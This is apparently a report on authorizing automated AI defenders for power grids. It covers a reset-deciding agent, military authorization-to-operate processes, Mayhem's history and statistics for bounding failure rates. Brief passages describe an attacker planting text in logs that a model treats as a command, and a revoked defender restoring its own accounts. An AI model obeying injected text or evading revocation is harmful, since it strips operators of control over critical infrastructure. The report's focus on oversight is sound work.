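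A passive monitor receives a copy of the traffic from a network switch, so the original messages still arrive if the monitor crashes or raises a false alarm. A blocking device sits in the path of the messages. It can discard a command to open a breaker because of a false alarm, and a crash may cut the connection. The risk is probably greatest during a storm, when operators send unusual commands and engineers log in from unusual places. A detector that looks for departures from normal behavior could block those commands and logins when they are most needed.

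Passive monitoring alone would not have stopped the file-destroying program at the Polish heat and power plant. Engineers accept that protective relays will sometimes trip unnecessarily because they can calculate the damage from waiting, but utilities rarely have comparable figures for an intrusion.

### An agent that restarts computers and water tanks

Le and Stadler, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, trained an agent to decide when to interrupt a process. Every 30 seconds, it can do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset all of them. A reset restarts the target, replaces its login credentials and changes its network address. This shuts out an intruder but can briefly interrupt operations. The agent is a small learned model with seven possible actions, a range closer to a relay's than to that of a language model with a command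 line.

Le and Stadler's plant was a software replica of an industrial network, built from containers (isolated programs that each imitated one machine). They attacked the replica repeatedly and recorded its traffic over 40,000 intervals of 30 seconds, or about 14 days.

The agent has to detect the intruder indirectly, from six packet counts per interval: one for traffic between the parts of the network, three for traffic between the supervisory computers and the office network, and two for traffic between the tank controllers and the supervisory network. Engineers' ordinary work also produces packets, so a high count may have nothing to do with the intruder.

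The best version of the agent uses these counts to estimate how far an attack has progressed. It keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network (Pogorelec, 2026, *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*). In some guesses, the intruder has only discovered a workstation, while in others the intruder has broken into it. After each interval, the agent updates the guesses using a model of the attacker's behavior and favors those that fit the new counts. If 300 of the 500 guesses then place the intruder inside the workstation, the agent puts the chance of a break-in at 60%.

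Le and Stadler assigned a cost to each stage of an attack and to each reset:

| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Intruder has scanned a computer | 0.2 per interval |
| Intruder has broken into a computer | 1.5 per interval |
| Intruder has learned from it how to control the tanks | 3.5 per interval |
| Intruder has tampered with a tank process | 10 per interval |
| Defender resets a computer | 2 |
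| Defender resets a tank process | 3 |

The agent learned by trying different responses in a simulator and gradually lowering the total cost. Each training run covered 5 million intervals, or nearly five years of operation, and the agent settled on a strategy in about an hour.

The penalties for restarts and tampering strongly affect how readily the agent restarts a tank. A restart carries a penalty of 3, and each interval of tampering carries a penalty of 10. If tampering would otherwise last one interval, a restart is worthwhile when the chance of tampering exceeds 30%. If it would last ten intervals, or five minutes, the threshold falls to 3%. On a real boiler, an unnecessary restart could do much more harm relative to the attack, so the owner would have to retrain the agent with figures for that plant.

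The agent faced three simulated attackers. One headed straight for the tanks, another explored first, and the third avoided machines that the defender had recently reset. In 20 trials of 50 minutes against each attacker, the agent performed nearly as well as a comparison agent that could see everything the attacker did. It also beat two simpler agents that worked directly from recent packet counts. In the simulator, it beat a fixed rule that reset a machine when its estimated risk passed a threshold. It performed worse on the replica network than in the simulator, as Le and Stadler had expected.

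Total cost is a poor measure of how often the agent restarts a healthy process, the error a plant operator would ask about first. The total combines damage from attacks with the cost of resets, so an agent that resets too often can score the same as one that acts too late. An attacker was also active in every trial, whereas a real plant may go months without one. At one decision every 30 seconds, the agent would make 2,880 decisions on a day without an attack. If it wrongly reset something in a hypothetical 0.1% of them, the plant would have about three needless resets that day.

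The agent also has an advantage because, as Pogorelec points out, the model the agent uses to update its guesses includes a description of how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler would have needed about 100 million measurements to learn how traffic varies with every network state and defensive action, so they assumed traffic depends only on what the attacker has just done. The agent's model therefore ignores the extra traffic a reset can cause. They also assumed that every action takes effect immediately, did not test other network layouts, and left operational safety for later work. They plan to test the method on industrial equipment with a partner.

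NERC's outage records give a rough idea of how much disruption resetting a supervisory computer might cause a power utility. Between 2020 and 2024, reported failures of the software that control rooms use to monitor and control the grid lasted 77 minutes on average. None of the 42 failures in 2024 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer supply, although operators completely lost monitoring or control in 27 of them. So a mistaken reset of one supervisory computer on a calm day would probably be tolerable. But restarting a controller affects the physical process directly, so a utility should want much stronger evidence before allowing it.

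Pogorelec suggests a more modest use for the method, in which a control room would display the estimated probability that an intruder has taken over each computer and a person would decide what to reset. Staff could then use the agent's best feature, its ability to combine many weak signals, without giving the agent permission to change the system.

### What operators delegate to AI now

In November, Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reported that, according to department officials, AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Software can do both jobs using diagrams, copies of programs and exported data. Getting a dependency wrong in the model doesn't open a breaker, though engineers may waste time or protect the wrong substation first.

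*Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic launched in October with partners including Booz Allen, CrowdStrike, Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Anthropic supplies models, engineers and threat research, and the partners use them to find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems. Anthropic says several partners were already using Claude for such fixes.

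Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source software. Claude writes reports on flaws and suggests fixes, which the service sends to the software's maintainers without human review. Some reports may be wrong and waste the maintainers' time, but the service can only recommend changes, so maintainers can reject a bad suggestion before it reaches anyone's equipment.

Fixing a utility's system with Claude does not always require privileged access. An equipment maker could use Claude to correct the code in its own product and release an ordinary patch, which the utility would test and install under its existing change-control procedures. Claude would need privileged access if a consultant had it alter firewall rules or replace files on the utility's running servers. Sabin reports that it is unclear how the partners will test and deploy fixes without disrupting utilities. Before signing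 a contract, a utility should find out which kind of fix it is buying and who can stop the work if a control-room screen goes blank.

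## How do armed forces decide that a system may operate?

In the US military, nobody may put a computer system into operation until a named official has accepted its remaining risk in writing. This decision, called an authorization to operate (ATO), applies to weapons, office networks, and the control systems that run a base's electricity supply. A utility could learn from this approach because companies often leave it unclear who answers for an AI system. It could also learn from the approach's failures, since critics blame the process for leaving finished software fixes unused.

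The Department of Defense sets the rules in *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), also known as Instruction 8510.01. The instruction adopts the Risk Management Framework, which NIST set out for federal agencies in its publication SP 800-37. The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. In September 2025 the department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced a replacement, but the older process was still in use in 2026.

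### From a boundary to a signature

Suppose an Air Force base generates its own electricity and wants an AI defender that can disable accounts and install patches on the control servers. During preparation, an authorizing official sets the system's boundary, which determines which machines and software one authorization will cover.

The authorizing official must work for the government and understand the technology. A representative may do much of the work, but only the official may make the final decision. The department recommends choosing officials from the organizations that depend on the system, not only from IT departments. At the base, this would favor someone accountable for keeping the power on.

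In the categorize step, the system's owner rates how much harm would follow if outsiders read the system's information, someone altered it, or the system became unavailable. For a power plant, the last two would probably matter most.

The owner then selects controls, which are safeguards meant to reduce these risks. A control can be an encrypted connection, a locked cabinet or a rule that two people must approve each new account. *Outpaced* (Carroll 2026), a study for CSET, reports that NIST's catalog contains more than 1,000 controls, of which several hundred apply to most military systems. The owner can tailor the list to the system, and the official approves the result. A program designed for an already authorized platform can inherit more than 80% of its controls from that platform.

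The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies the instruction's requirements to AI systems, so an AI defender goes through the same process as other software. Its owner would still need controls for risks that ordinary software doesn't have, such as an attacker planting text in a log file that the model then treats as a command.

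After the owner implements and documents the controls, an assessor checks them. The authorizing official chooses the assessor and decides how independent that person must be. At the base, the assessor might confirm that the defender can't log in to machines outside its approved list. The defender could pass that test, and every check on its passwords, encryption and logs, and still make bad decisions within its limits, such as disabling the wrong account. Assessment reports must also include results from operational tests, which are more likely to reveal such mistakes.

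The owner records any remaining weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones, along with how and when someone will fix them. One entry might state that nobody has tested the defender during a generator failure and give a date for the test. The plan lets the official approve a system with known faults without losing track of them.

Finally, the official reviews the security plan, the assessment report and the list of open weaknesses, and signs a decision. If the risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of that branch must first record whether they agree. The official must also tell the system's operators what could happen if a risk remains. Control-room staff at the base would therefore know that the defender might lock out an engineer. Once the system is running, its owner monitors it and has it tested and reviewed at least once a year.

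### Four possible decisions

The Defense Acquisition University's *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework* gives four examples of what an official can decide. The last column shows how each might apply to the base's defender.

| Decision | What it permits | Possible use for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Normal operation until the authorization expires | It may disable accounts and install patches |
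| Authorization with conditions | Operation within stated limits | It may disable accounts, but a person must approve patches |
| Interim authorization to test | Testing only | It may work on a spare control server during a planned trial |
| Denial | No operation | It stays off |

An authorization can last up to three years. Carroll reports that officials often grant less, such as one year when a program has no guaranteed funding beyond that, because an unfunded program can't keep its system secure.

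System owners must follow the official's written directions on patching and accounts. An official could therefore write an authorization that limits an automated defender to making recommendations at first, and extend its authority later.

The official may also downgrade or revoke an authorization at any time. Revoking it doesn't stop a defender that is already running, so someone has to disable the defender's accounts, and the defender must not be able to restore them.

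### Who owns the risk when a defender reaches other systems?

Under the instruction, a component of a larger system needs an assessment but doesn't need its own authorization. If the base installs the defender on the control servers as a component, the defender falls inside the power plant's boundary, and one official accepts the risk for both. The plant's risk rating must reflect the most severe threat to any of its components, so the official can't treat the defender as a minor addition.

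It is harder to draw a boundary around a defender that serves many systems. Suppose it runs on two servers in a central office and has root access to 300 others, which belong to 40 different systems. A boundary around the two central servers would understate the defender's importance, because nearly all the harm it could do lies outside them. It would be more accurate to rate the defender by the most important machine it can change.

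Each of the 40 systems has its own authorization and an official who is accountable for it. Owners must share authorization information when they connect systems across a boundary, and program managers must enforce the officials' decisions on connected systems. The power plant's official could therefore let the defender observe but not patch, even if the official for the central office had approved both. If the defender still shut down the plant, a written record would show who had accepted which risk.

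An exception for shared systems weakens this arrangement. A department-wide committee can accept the risk of a shared system on everyone's behalf, and a receiving organization then "may not refuse to deploy the system." An official could therefore be accountable for a plant that contains a defender they would have rejected.

The military already has this problem with human defenders. Carroll describes disputes in which security operations centers, the teams that watch for intruders, ask for administrator access to applications they don't fully understand. They could accidentally cause the outages they are supposed to prevent. Documentation rarely explains which screen a control room depends on during a storm, so an AI defender might lack that knowledge too, even if it could read the documentation faster than a new analyst.

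An authorization also covers people, procedures and technology, and it applies to one mission. If an official at another base has approved the same defender, the power plant's official may reuse the test results, a practice called reciprocity, but still has to decide whether they apply to the plant. This is sensible for a defender because disabling an account has different consequences in a control room than on an office network.

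The armed forces have also given some of these decisions to officials closer to the people who depend on the systems. The U.S. Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025) lets corps commanders appoint authorizing officials so that operations can continue. Local officials know more about the harm an outage would cause, but they may know less about the software, and they have a stronger reason to approve whatever the mission needs that week.

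### Is a model update a significant change?

Program staff must start or update the framework's steps whenever they significantly modify a system. The U.S. Air Force's *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization* similarly requires a new review when a modification affects the system's cybersecurity risk. An authorization's expiry also triggers a review.

Carroll points out that "significant" has no precise definition. A program manager with an important update can install it and hope the official agrees it was minor, or wait months for a review. Both choices carry risks, and the official's staff may be too busy to say which they prefer.

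This ambiguity gets worse when the vendor replaces the model behind the base's defender. The defender keeps the same accounts, network connections and permissions, so every control the assessor checked still works. But the new model may disable accounts on weaker evidence or write different patches. If the model runs in the vendor's cloud, nothing changes on the base's machines, and staff might not notice the replacement.

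A new model should count as a significant change if the defender can act without approval, because the model's decisions are then the main source of risk. An official could reasonably accept a shorter check for a defender that only raises alerts. A separate question is whether the old model's track record is evidence of how the new one will perform. Vendors now replace their leading models every few months, so a full review each time could leave a defender permanently waiting for approval. A base could instead keep an older model it has already tested, but it would then face attackers who use newer ones.

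### Continuous authorization

The military handles frequent software updates through continuous authorization. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained approval for its development pipeline, the tools and steps it used to build, test and release software. Its developers could then release tested updates without a new authorization for each one.

A February 2022 memo from the Department of Defense (2022) set conditions for this arrangement. The authorizing official must be able to show three things:

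- Staff can see the important security activity inside the boundary and continuously monitor the controls.
- They can actively defend the system against attacks.
- They use approved DevSecOps practices, in which developers build in security from the start and release small updates often.

Later guidance, the Department of Defense's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, bases continuous authorization on continually assessing the organization's processes, its teams' skills and its development platform. An organization that qualifies may keep adding subsystems within its boundary if they stay within agreed risk limits. ExecutiveGov reports that a cybersecurity service provider must monitor the whole boundary for malicious activity, while automated tools track the security of applications in production. Reports on unexpected changes also go into the risk analysis.

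According to Federal News Network, the department can revoke a continuous authorization at any time, for example if monitoring shows that a system's security has become poor. Under the memo, scanning for flaws and patching them are not enough for active defense, so an automated defender that can contain an attack could help a system qualify. But if the authorization depends on the defender, an official may hesitate to switch it off when it starts to misbehave.

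Continuous authorization suits software that the military builds itself, but a vendor trains an AI model in its own facilities, outside any pipeline that the base's official has approved. The base could still run every new model through a fixed set of tests on a copy of its control system. The official could then authorize that testing process instead of each model, which would make the quality of the tests more important than the official's approval.

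Some organizations have used continuous authorization as a shortcut. In *History*, Rise8, a company that helps agencies with these approvals, describes groups that gained the freedom to release software continuously "without doing the work." Rise8 calls this "Shadow ATO" and sees the 2022 memo as an attempt to clean it up, although it thinks the memo misapplies NIST's framework. Rise8's business depends on agencies wanting a more rigorous method, but the danger it describes is real because releases are much easier to automate than good judgment about them.

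Carroll adds that continuous authorization speeds up updates but doesn't make a first authorization easier to get. A new AI defender would still have to go through the full process once.

### The 2025 replacement

In September 2025 the US Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its Risk Management Framework. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) quotes the department as calling the old framework "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes." The new construct has five phases. MeriTalk reports that the first builds security into a system's design and the second implements that design. The construct's ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring, reciprocity and a focus on critical controls.

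The largest practical change would be to rank the controls. Under the older process, some authorizing officials want every applicable control in place before they sign, while others accept a small set of critical ones. A shared list of critical controls would give developers of automated defenders a clearer target. The list would also need to cover the defender's decisions, such as how often it isolates the wrong machine. Otherwise, a developer could meet the target without showing that the defender is safe.

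In *Outpaced*, published eleven months later in August 2026, Carroll judges the replacement too recent to assess and still treats the older framework as the one that governs authorizations. She also expects the replacement to help cloud applications more than AI systems that run on equipment in the field, which could include an AI defender inside a power plant. *Cybersecurity Guidelines for Project Development*, from CTTSO, a military office that funds new technology, refers developers to Instruction 8510.01.

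The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said at a 2026 conference that the department was "already moving out on overhauling" the framework and the ATO process. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that Davies wants continuous monitoring to replace compliance checklists and a larger role for commercial tools. Davies also said that no algorithm or AI agent could replace a well-trained human defender.

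Preparing for both versions is probably sensible for anyone seeking approval for a defender today. Evidence from continuous monitoring is useful under either version, and both keep the official who accepts the risk.

### What happened to Mayhem

The US military had an early chance to use an automated defender that could write and install its own patches. In 2017 the Pentagon's office for buying from start-ups gave a two-year, seven-figure contract to ForAllSecure, whose system Mayhem had won the Cyber Grand Challenge the year before. The contract was part of Project Voltron, an effort to find flaws in military software, including software on Navy ships and aircraft.

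CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* reported that the contract covered only defensive uses, including continuous penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) and custom patching. Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, said the military was largely interested in Mayhem's "self-healing" abilities. He presented Mayhem as a way to patch critical systems that must not crash.

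ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* recounts that the military users advised the company to narrow its focus to finding vulnerabilities. In 2020 the company won a larger contract, worth up to $45 million. Defense Daily's *DoD Awards ForAllSecure $45 Million For New Tool To Detect Weapon System* lists two Air Force cyber units, the Naval Sea Systems Command and an Army research center as the first users, and says their task was to check weapon systems for flaws.

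The people who bought and sold this work said it went well. The Defense Innovation Unit, as the Pentagon's start-up office is now called, told Inside Defense that Project Voltron's tools had found unknown flaws in aircraft software within minutes. The unit's *ForAllSecure — Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)* describes Mayhem as testing important software before developers release it into production. It doesn't describe any patching of running systems, despite "remediation" in its title.

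No public account shows Mayhem patching a live military system. ForAllSecure's *Case Study* says the department wanted a product that could deploy patches in real time, but the results it reports come from testing by more than a dozen military organizations. Mayhem's findings can be classified, so the military may have used it in unreported ways, but ForAllSecure had a strong commercial reason to publicize live patching if it could.

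ForAllSecure concluded from market research, which covered more than the military, that the world was not ready for fully autonomous patching. It blamed the law rather than the technology. Lawyers worried that customers who let Mayhem alter a vendor's program might break the software license or lose the right to support. The company had an interest in describing its patches as ready, and the contest had tested them only on small programs without vendors or licenses. Still, utilities face a similar obstacle, since their control-system vendors can also withdraw support.

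The accounts don't mention an authorizing official refusing to let Mayhem patch a live system. The users seem to have chosen the job that needed the least access and that already saved them a great deal of expert time. A utility might make the same choice, especially if its vendor won't accept patches from anyone else.

### Does authorization reward paperwork?

Carroll's most serious example of delay comes from a podcast with Bryon Kroger, a former intelligence officer who founded Rise8. Kroger believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths while critical fixes waited for authorization. The events are hard to check, and his company benefits from demand for faster approvals, but the example shows what can be at stake when a fix is late.

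Carroll looked for government figures on how long authorizations take and found none. An internal survey by a cybersecurity company covered 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months. More than half lost time waiting for login credentials or access to the websites with the necessary forms.

Carroll traces part of the problem to the officials' incentives. Federal law makes them accountable for data breaches but not for delays. An official therefore takes little personal risk by asking for another document, but may have to answer for approving a system that attackers later break into. Some officials have only a handful of staff and are responsible for hundreds of systems. They don't have time to examine the technology, so they may judge a system by whether its paperwork looks complete.

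Assessors can also lack the right knowledge. Some have demanded documents about hardware from programs that run entirely in the cloud. An assessor who struggles with cloud software is unlikely to find subtle faults in an AI defender's decisions.

Audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, support some of these complaints. In 2021 the GAO reviewed five weapons programs and found that three had signed contracts without cybersecurity process requirements. Some contracts used phrases such as "comply with the RMF," which contractors told the auditors were too vague to act on. The framework can thus generate a lot of paperwork late in a project because nobody wrote down the requirements at the start.

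Defenders of the process argue, with good reason, that an authorization is often an official's only means of making a program improve its security. If officials approve systems before the important controls are in place, some programs may never finish the work. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group, once proposed dropping the compliance requirements and making vendors pay for failures afterward. Carroll, despite her criticism of the process, rejects this proposal because a payment can't repair a compromised military mission. Her objection also applies to grid operators, since a payment can't undo a regional blackout.

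Program managers and vendors also cause delays. GAO reported in 2024 that, according to agencies, cloud companies seeking federal authorization frequently submitted incomplete documentation. Much of the time Carroll describes is spent finding the right official and learning what that official wants, before anyone assesses risk. US intelligence agencies, which have a simpler structure and a single process, can be faster. This suggests a review can be both serious and reasonably quick if one organization runs it.

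Congress has tried to change the incentives. Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires deadlines for authorizations, a way to appeal delays, and written reasons when officials miss a deadline. The department must also report its decisions to Congress twice a year. These rules could get good systems approved sooner, but an official under time pressure may also approve a defender that needs more testing. The reports would be more useful if they also counted the outages and intrusions that followed each decision.

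### What a utility could borrow

A utility could adopt the military's basic decision document without most of the bureaucracy. One executive would sign a few pages that name the machines the defender may change, its level of authority, its known weaknesses and the date its permission ends. The authorization should also end if the vendor replaces the model. At North American utilities, the signer could be the CIP Senior Manager, who must already approve extensions to patching plans. The head of grid operations should probably sign too, because control-room staff will have to cope with the defender's mistakes.

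A permission that covers only testing would be just as useful. Without it, a utility may feel it must either reject an automated defender or buy it for full use. A time-limited trial lets staff gather evidence on their own equipment, and the utility can end the trial without admitting that a large purchase failed.

A single utility would avoid many of the delays that Carroll describes. Its staff know who the responsible executive is, and they don't need separate approvals from the Army and the Navy. But a utility with few staff may have nobody independent enough to assess the defender. It could hire an outside assessor, as federal agencies do. Those agencies are not allowed to let a contractor accept the risk, and a utility should not let its defender's vendor accept it either.

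Other parts of the military process don't transfer to private utilities. An authorizing official can draw on threat reports from the National Security Agency, while a utility sees only what the government and security companies choose to share. The official also accepts risks to the nation on behalf of the government. A utility executive can't accept risk on behalf of the hospitals and neighboring utilities that would suffer if the utility's defender caused a blackout. The executive's approval also doesn't excuse the utility from a CIP deadline or a fine.

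## How long a record of safe operation is enough?

An executive who authorizes an automated defender needs to estimate how often it will do harm. Its past actions are the most direct evidence, but only a long record without failures can show that failures are rare. About 3,000 actions without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the defender fails less than once in 1,000 actions. A utility that installs 300 patches a year would need ten years to build that record, so it usually has to combine a shorter record with other evidence.

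### What a clean record shows

Suppose for now that every action has the same probability *f* of causing harm and that the outcome of one doesn't affect another. The chance that *n* actions all cause no harm is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* were 1%, a defender would get through 300 actions without causing harm only about 5% of the time. A utility that has seen 300 actions and no harm can therefore be fairly confident that *f* is below 1%.

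The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur just 5% of the time:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *f*, the left side is close to e raised to the power −*nf*. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *nf* must be about 3, which gives:

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

Very short records require the exact equation. After ten clean actions, for example, it gives an upper bound of 26%, while the approximation gives 30%. The true rate may be far lower.

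If the record contains a failure, the same method gives the failure rate at which a record that good or better would occur 5% of the time.

| Failures in the record | 95% upper bound | Actions needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 | Actions needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 | 78,000 |

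After a failure, a vendor may fix the fault and ask the utility to disregard the failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. They see no way to become confident in the repaired software except by running it for a long time without trouble. A cautious utility would keep the failure in the record or start a new record for the repaired software.

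Requiring a perfect record can also exclude defenders that are safe enough. A defender that fails once in 3,000 actions on average fails a third as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 actions without a failure. If the utility instead allows one failure in 4,700 actions, the defender's chance of passing rises to 53%. STAT COE (2013), a US military center for test planning, makes a similar criticism of a popular rule that allows one failure in a test three times as long as the required average time between failures. The rule gives only 80% confidence and still rejects acceptable systems.

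### A utility with 300 patches a year

After one year without a failure, this utility can estimate that its failure rate is below 1%. If one patch stopped a service during the year, that upper bound rises to 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take a century without a failure.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on what a failure costs. The table below puts the upper bound from each record into the earlier break-even example for a single control-center server. The last column assumes a failure costs ten times as much as in that example.

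| Clean patches | Upper bound | Patch now if the chance of attack exceeds (failure costs $500,000) | Patch now if the chance of attack exceeds (failure costs $5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.34% | 0.35% |

When a failure would be relatively cheap, one year without a bad patch is nearly as useful as a hundred, because even a short safe record brings the expected loss from a bad patch below the cost of the planned interruption. When a failure would be more expensive, the utility has good reason to wait for more evidence or to find a machine where a failure would cost less.

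### The limits of testing

Some failures are so serious that no feasible record could show they are rare enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

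Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last bug before the software met the target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The common bugs appear early, so the remaining ones are rare and slow to find.

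Self-driving cars have the same problem. Strigini (2021) cites a RAND calculation that applies the 3/*n* rule to miles driven. Cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a fatality rate of about one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run without failure for a certain time should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. On that basis, a utility whose defender has just completed its first year without failure should put the chance of a second at 50%.

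Testers can compress years of a defender's operation into a short test because it may make only a few decisions a day, while a flight computer makes ten a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could show that a system receiving one input a month meets even the aircraft target, if each test took a tenth of a second. But they add that someone must determine whether each answer was right. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to judge a decision, checking 3,000 of them takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

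Faster computers have made long tests easier to run since the 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) conclude in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the simulated environment and the method of judging answers can be trusted. They also argue that the limit on how reliable software can be shown to be depends on the system and the evidence available, and reject the common reading of their earlier work as setting one fixed limit for all software.

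Most of a utility's decisions don't need aircraft-level reliability. But to show that an action has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a regional blackout, a utility would need a record of 3 million actions without one, which would take 10,000 years at 300 actions a year. It therefore has to make such a blackout impossible, or at least very unlikely, by some means other than trusting the defender. British nuclear guidelines took this approach in the 1990s. Plant designers could not assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so those who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms.

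### Combining a record with other evidence

A utility usually has some opinion of an automated defender before it has an operating record, perhaps from laboratory results, reports from other customers, or machine-checked proofs for part of the software. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the record. The utility starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it after each observation. However, few people can justify a complete prior.

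Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, describe an assessor who can defend a single statement, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The method considers every prior consistent with that statement and picks the one that gives the worst result. After *n* clean actions, the expected failure rate, which is the chance that the next action fails, is at most:

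[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *α*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*α*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *α*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*α*]

Here *y* is the stated limit (1 in 1,000), *α* is the remaining doubt (10%), and *z* is the failure rate above *y* that gives the worst answer. The formula uses *y* as the defender's failure rate if the assessor's statement is right, so the defender only just meets the limit. If the statement is wrong, the formula uses *z*, which is high enough to matter but low enough for the defender to have had a clean record so far.

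| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | Worst case with no record | After 300 clean actions | After 3,000 clean actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.19% | 0.11% |

With good prior evidence, one clean year is therefore much stronger evidence of safety than the 3/*n* rule suggests. Most of the gain comes from ruling out a terrible defender. After that, further clean actions hardly help, because under this method the assessor still assumes that the defender is exactly at the limit. To get below 0.1%, the assessor needs stronger prior evidence, such as a reason to think that some kinds of fault are absent.

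The prior confidence needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a developer's previous *n* products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the next one has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of doing so. Eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence, provided the new product is similar to the old ones. Shellphish's experience in 2016 suggests that a developer's own tests are a poor basis for this figure.

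Winkler, Smith and Fryback object to deliberate caution of this kind in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative," because using an upper bound in further calculations can lead to bad decisions. The break-even table has this problem. After 300 clean patches, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, but an assessor who started out treating every rate as equally likely would now expect about 0.33%. If a failure would cost $5 million, patching is worthwhile above a 2% chance of attack using the bound, but above 0.9% using the estimate. A utility that used the bound and faced a 1.5% chance of attack would leave the flaw open, because it had been cautious about the risk of a failed patch but not about the risk of an attack. It seems sensible to use the best estimate when comparing costs, and the bound when deciding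 whether the evidence is strong enough to extend the defender's authority.

### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat actions as similar, independent trials. Suppose that 280 of the utility's 300 patches went to office computers and only 20 to control-center servers. The office patches are weak evidence about the servers, and 20 server patches without a failure only put the failure rate there below 14%. Each kind of action on each kind of machine needs its own count.

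The 300 installations may also come from a much smaller number of patches. If the defender installed 25 different patches on 12 identical machines each, the 11 repeat installations of each patch add little evidence about whether it is sound. The record then contains closer to 25 independent trials than 300, and the bound is 11%. One mistake can likewise affect many machines, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. A utility should count such a mistake once when estimating how often the defender errs, but count every affected machine when estimating the harm.

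Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence between tests can matter a great deal. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes what happens when a cautious assessor doubts that tests are independent. The assessor's confidence in the software grows with each clean test at first, then peaks and eventually falls toward zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the same effect when the other evidence is weak. One way to understand this is that an extremely long clean run may mean either that the software is very reliable or that the tests are so alike that they keep repeating the same success. A utility can avoid much of the problem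 by varying the tests instead of repeating easy ones.

A failure rate is an average over ordinary conditions, so it is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker chooses the conditions. For example, an automated defender might disable the wrong account whenever a log contains one unusual combination of entries. If that combination occurs by chance in one case in 10,000, a utility with 300 cases a year would expect to see it about once in 33 years. An attacker who discovers it can produce it every day. A clean record from a quiet year is therefore evidence mainly about accidental failures. To assess the risk from attacks, the utility needs skilled testers who try to make the defender misbehave. If they don't succeed, the result is useful only if they had enough time, information and access.

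### What carries over to a new version or site

A new model may need a new authorization, as in the military process, and the utility must also decide how much of the old record still counts. Littlewood and colleagues calculate how much an assessor can claim before testing a replacement. If the old system's failure rate is known to be *r* and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the worst-case expected failure rate is:

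1 − (1 − *r*)*c*

For an old rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, the result is 5.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the new version is worse, in which case the method assumes that it fails every time. That assumption is extreme, but a short test of the new version rules out the worst possibilities. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old version's probable failure rates as the prior for the new one, because this gives results that are too optimistic even when the new version is certain to be better.

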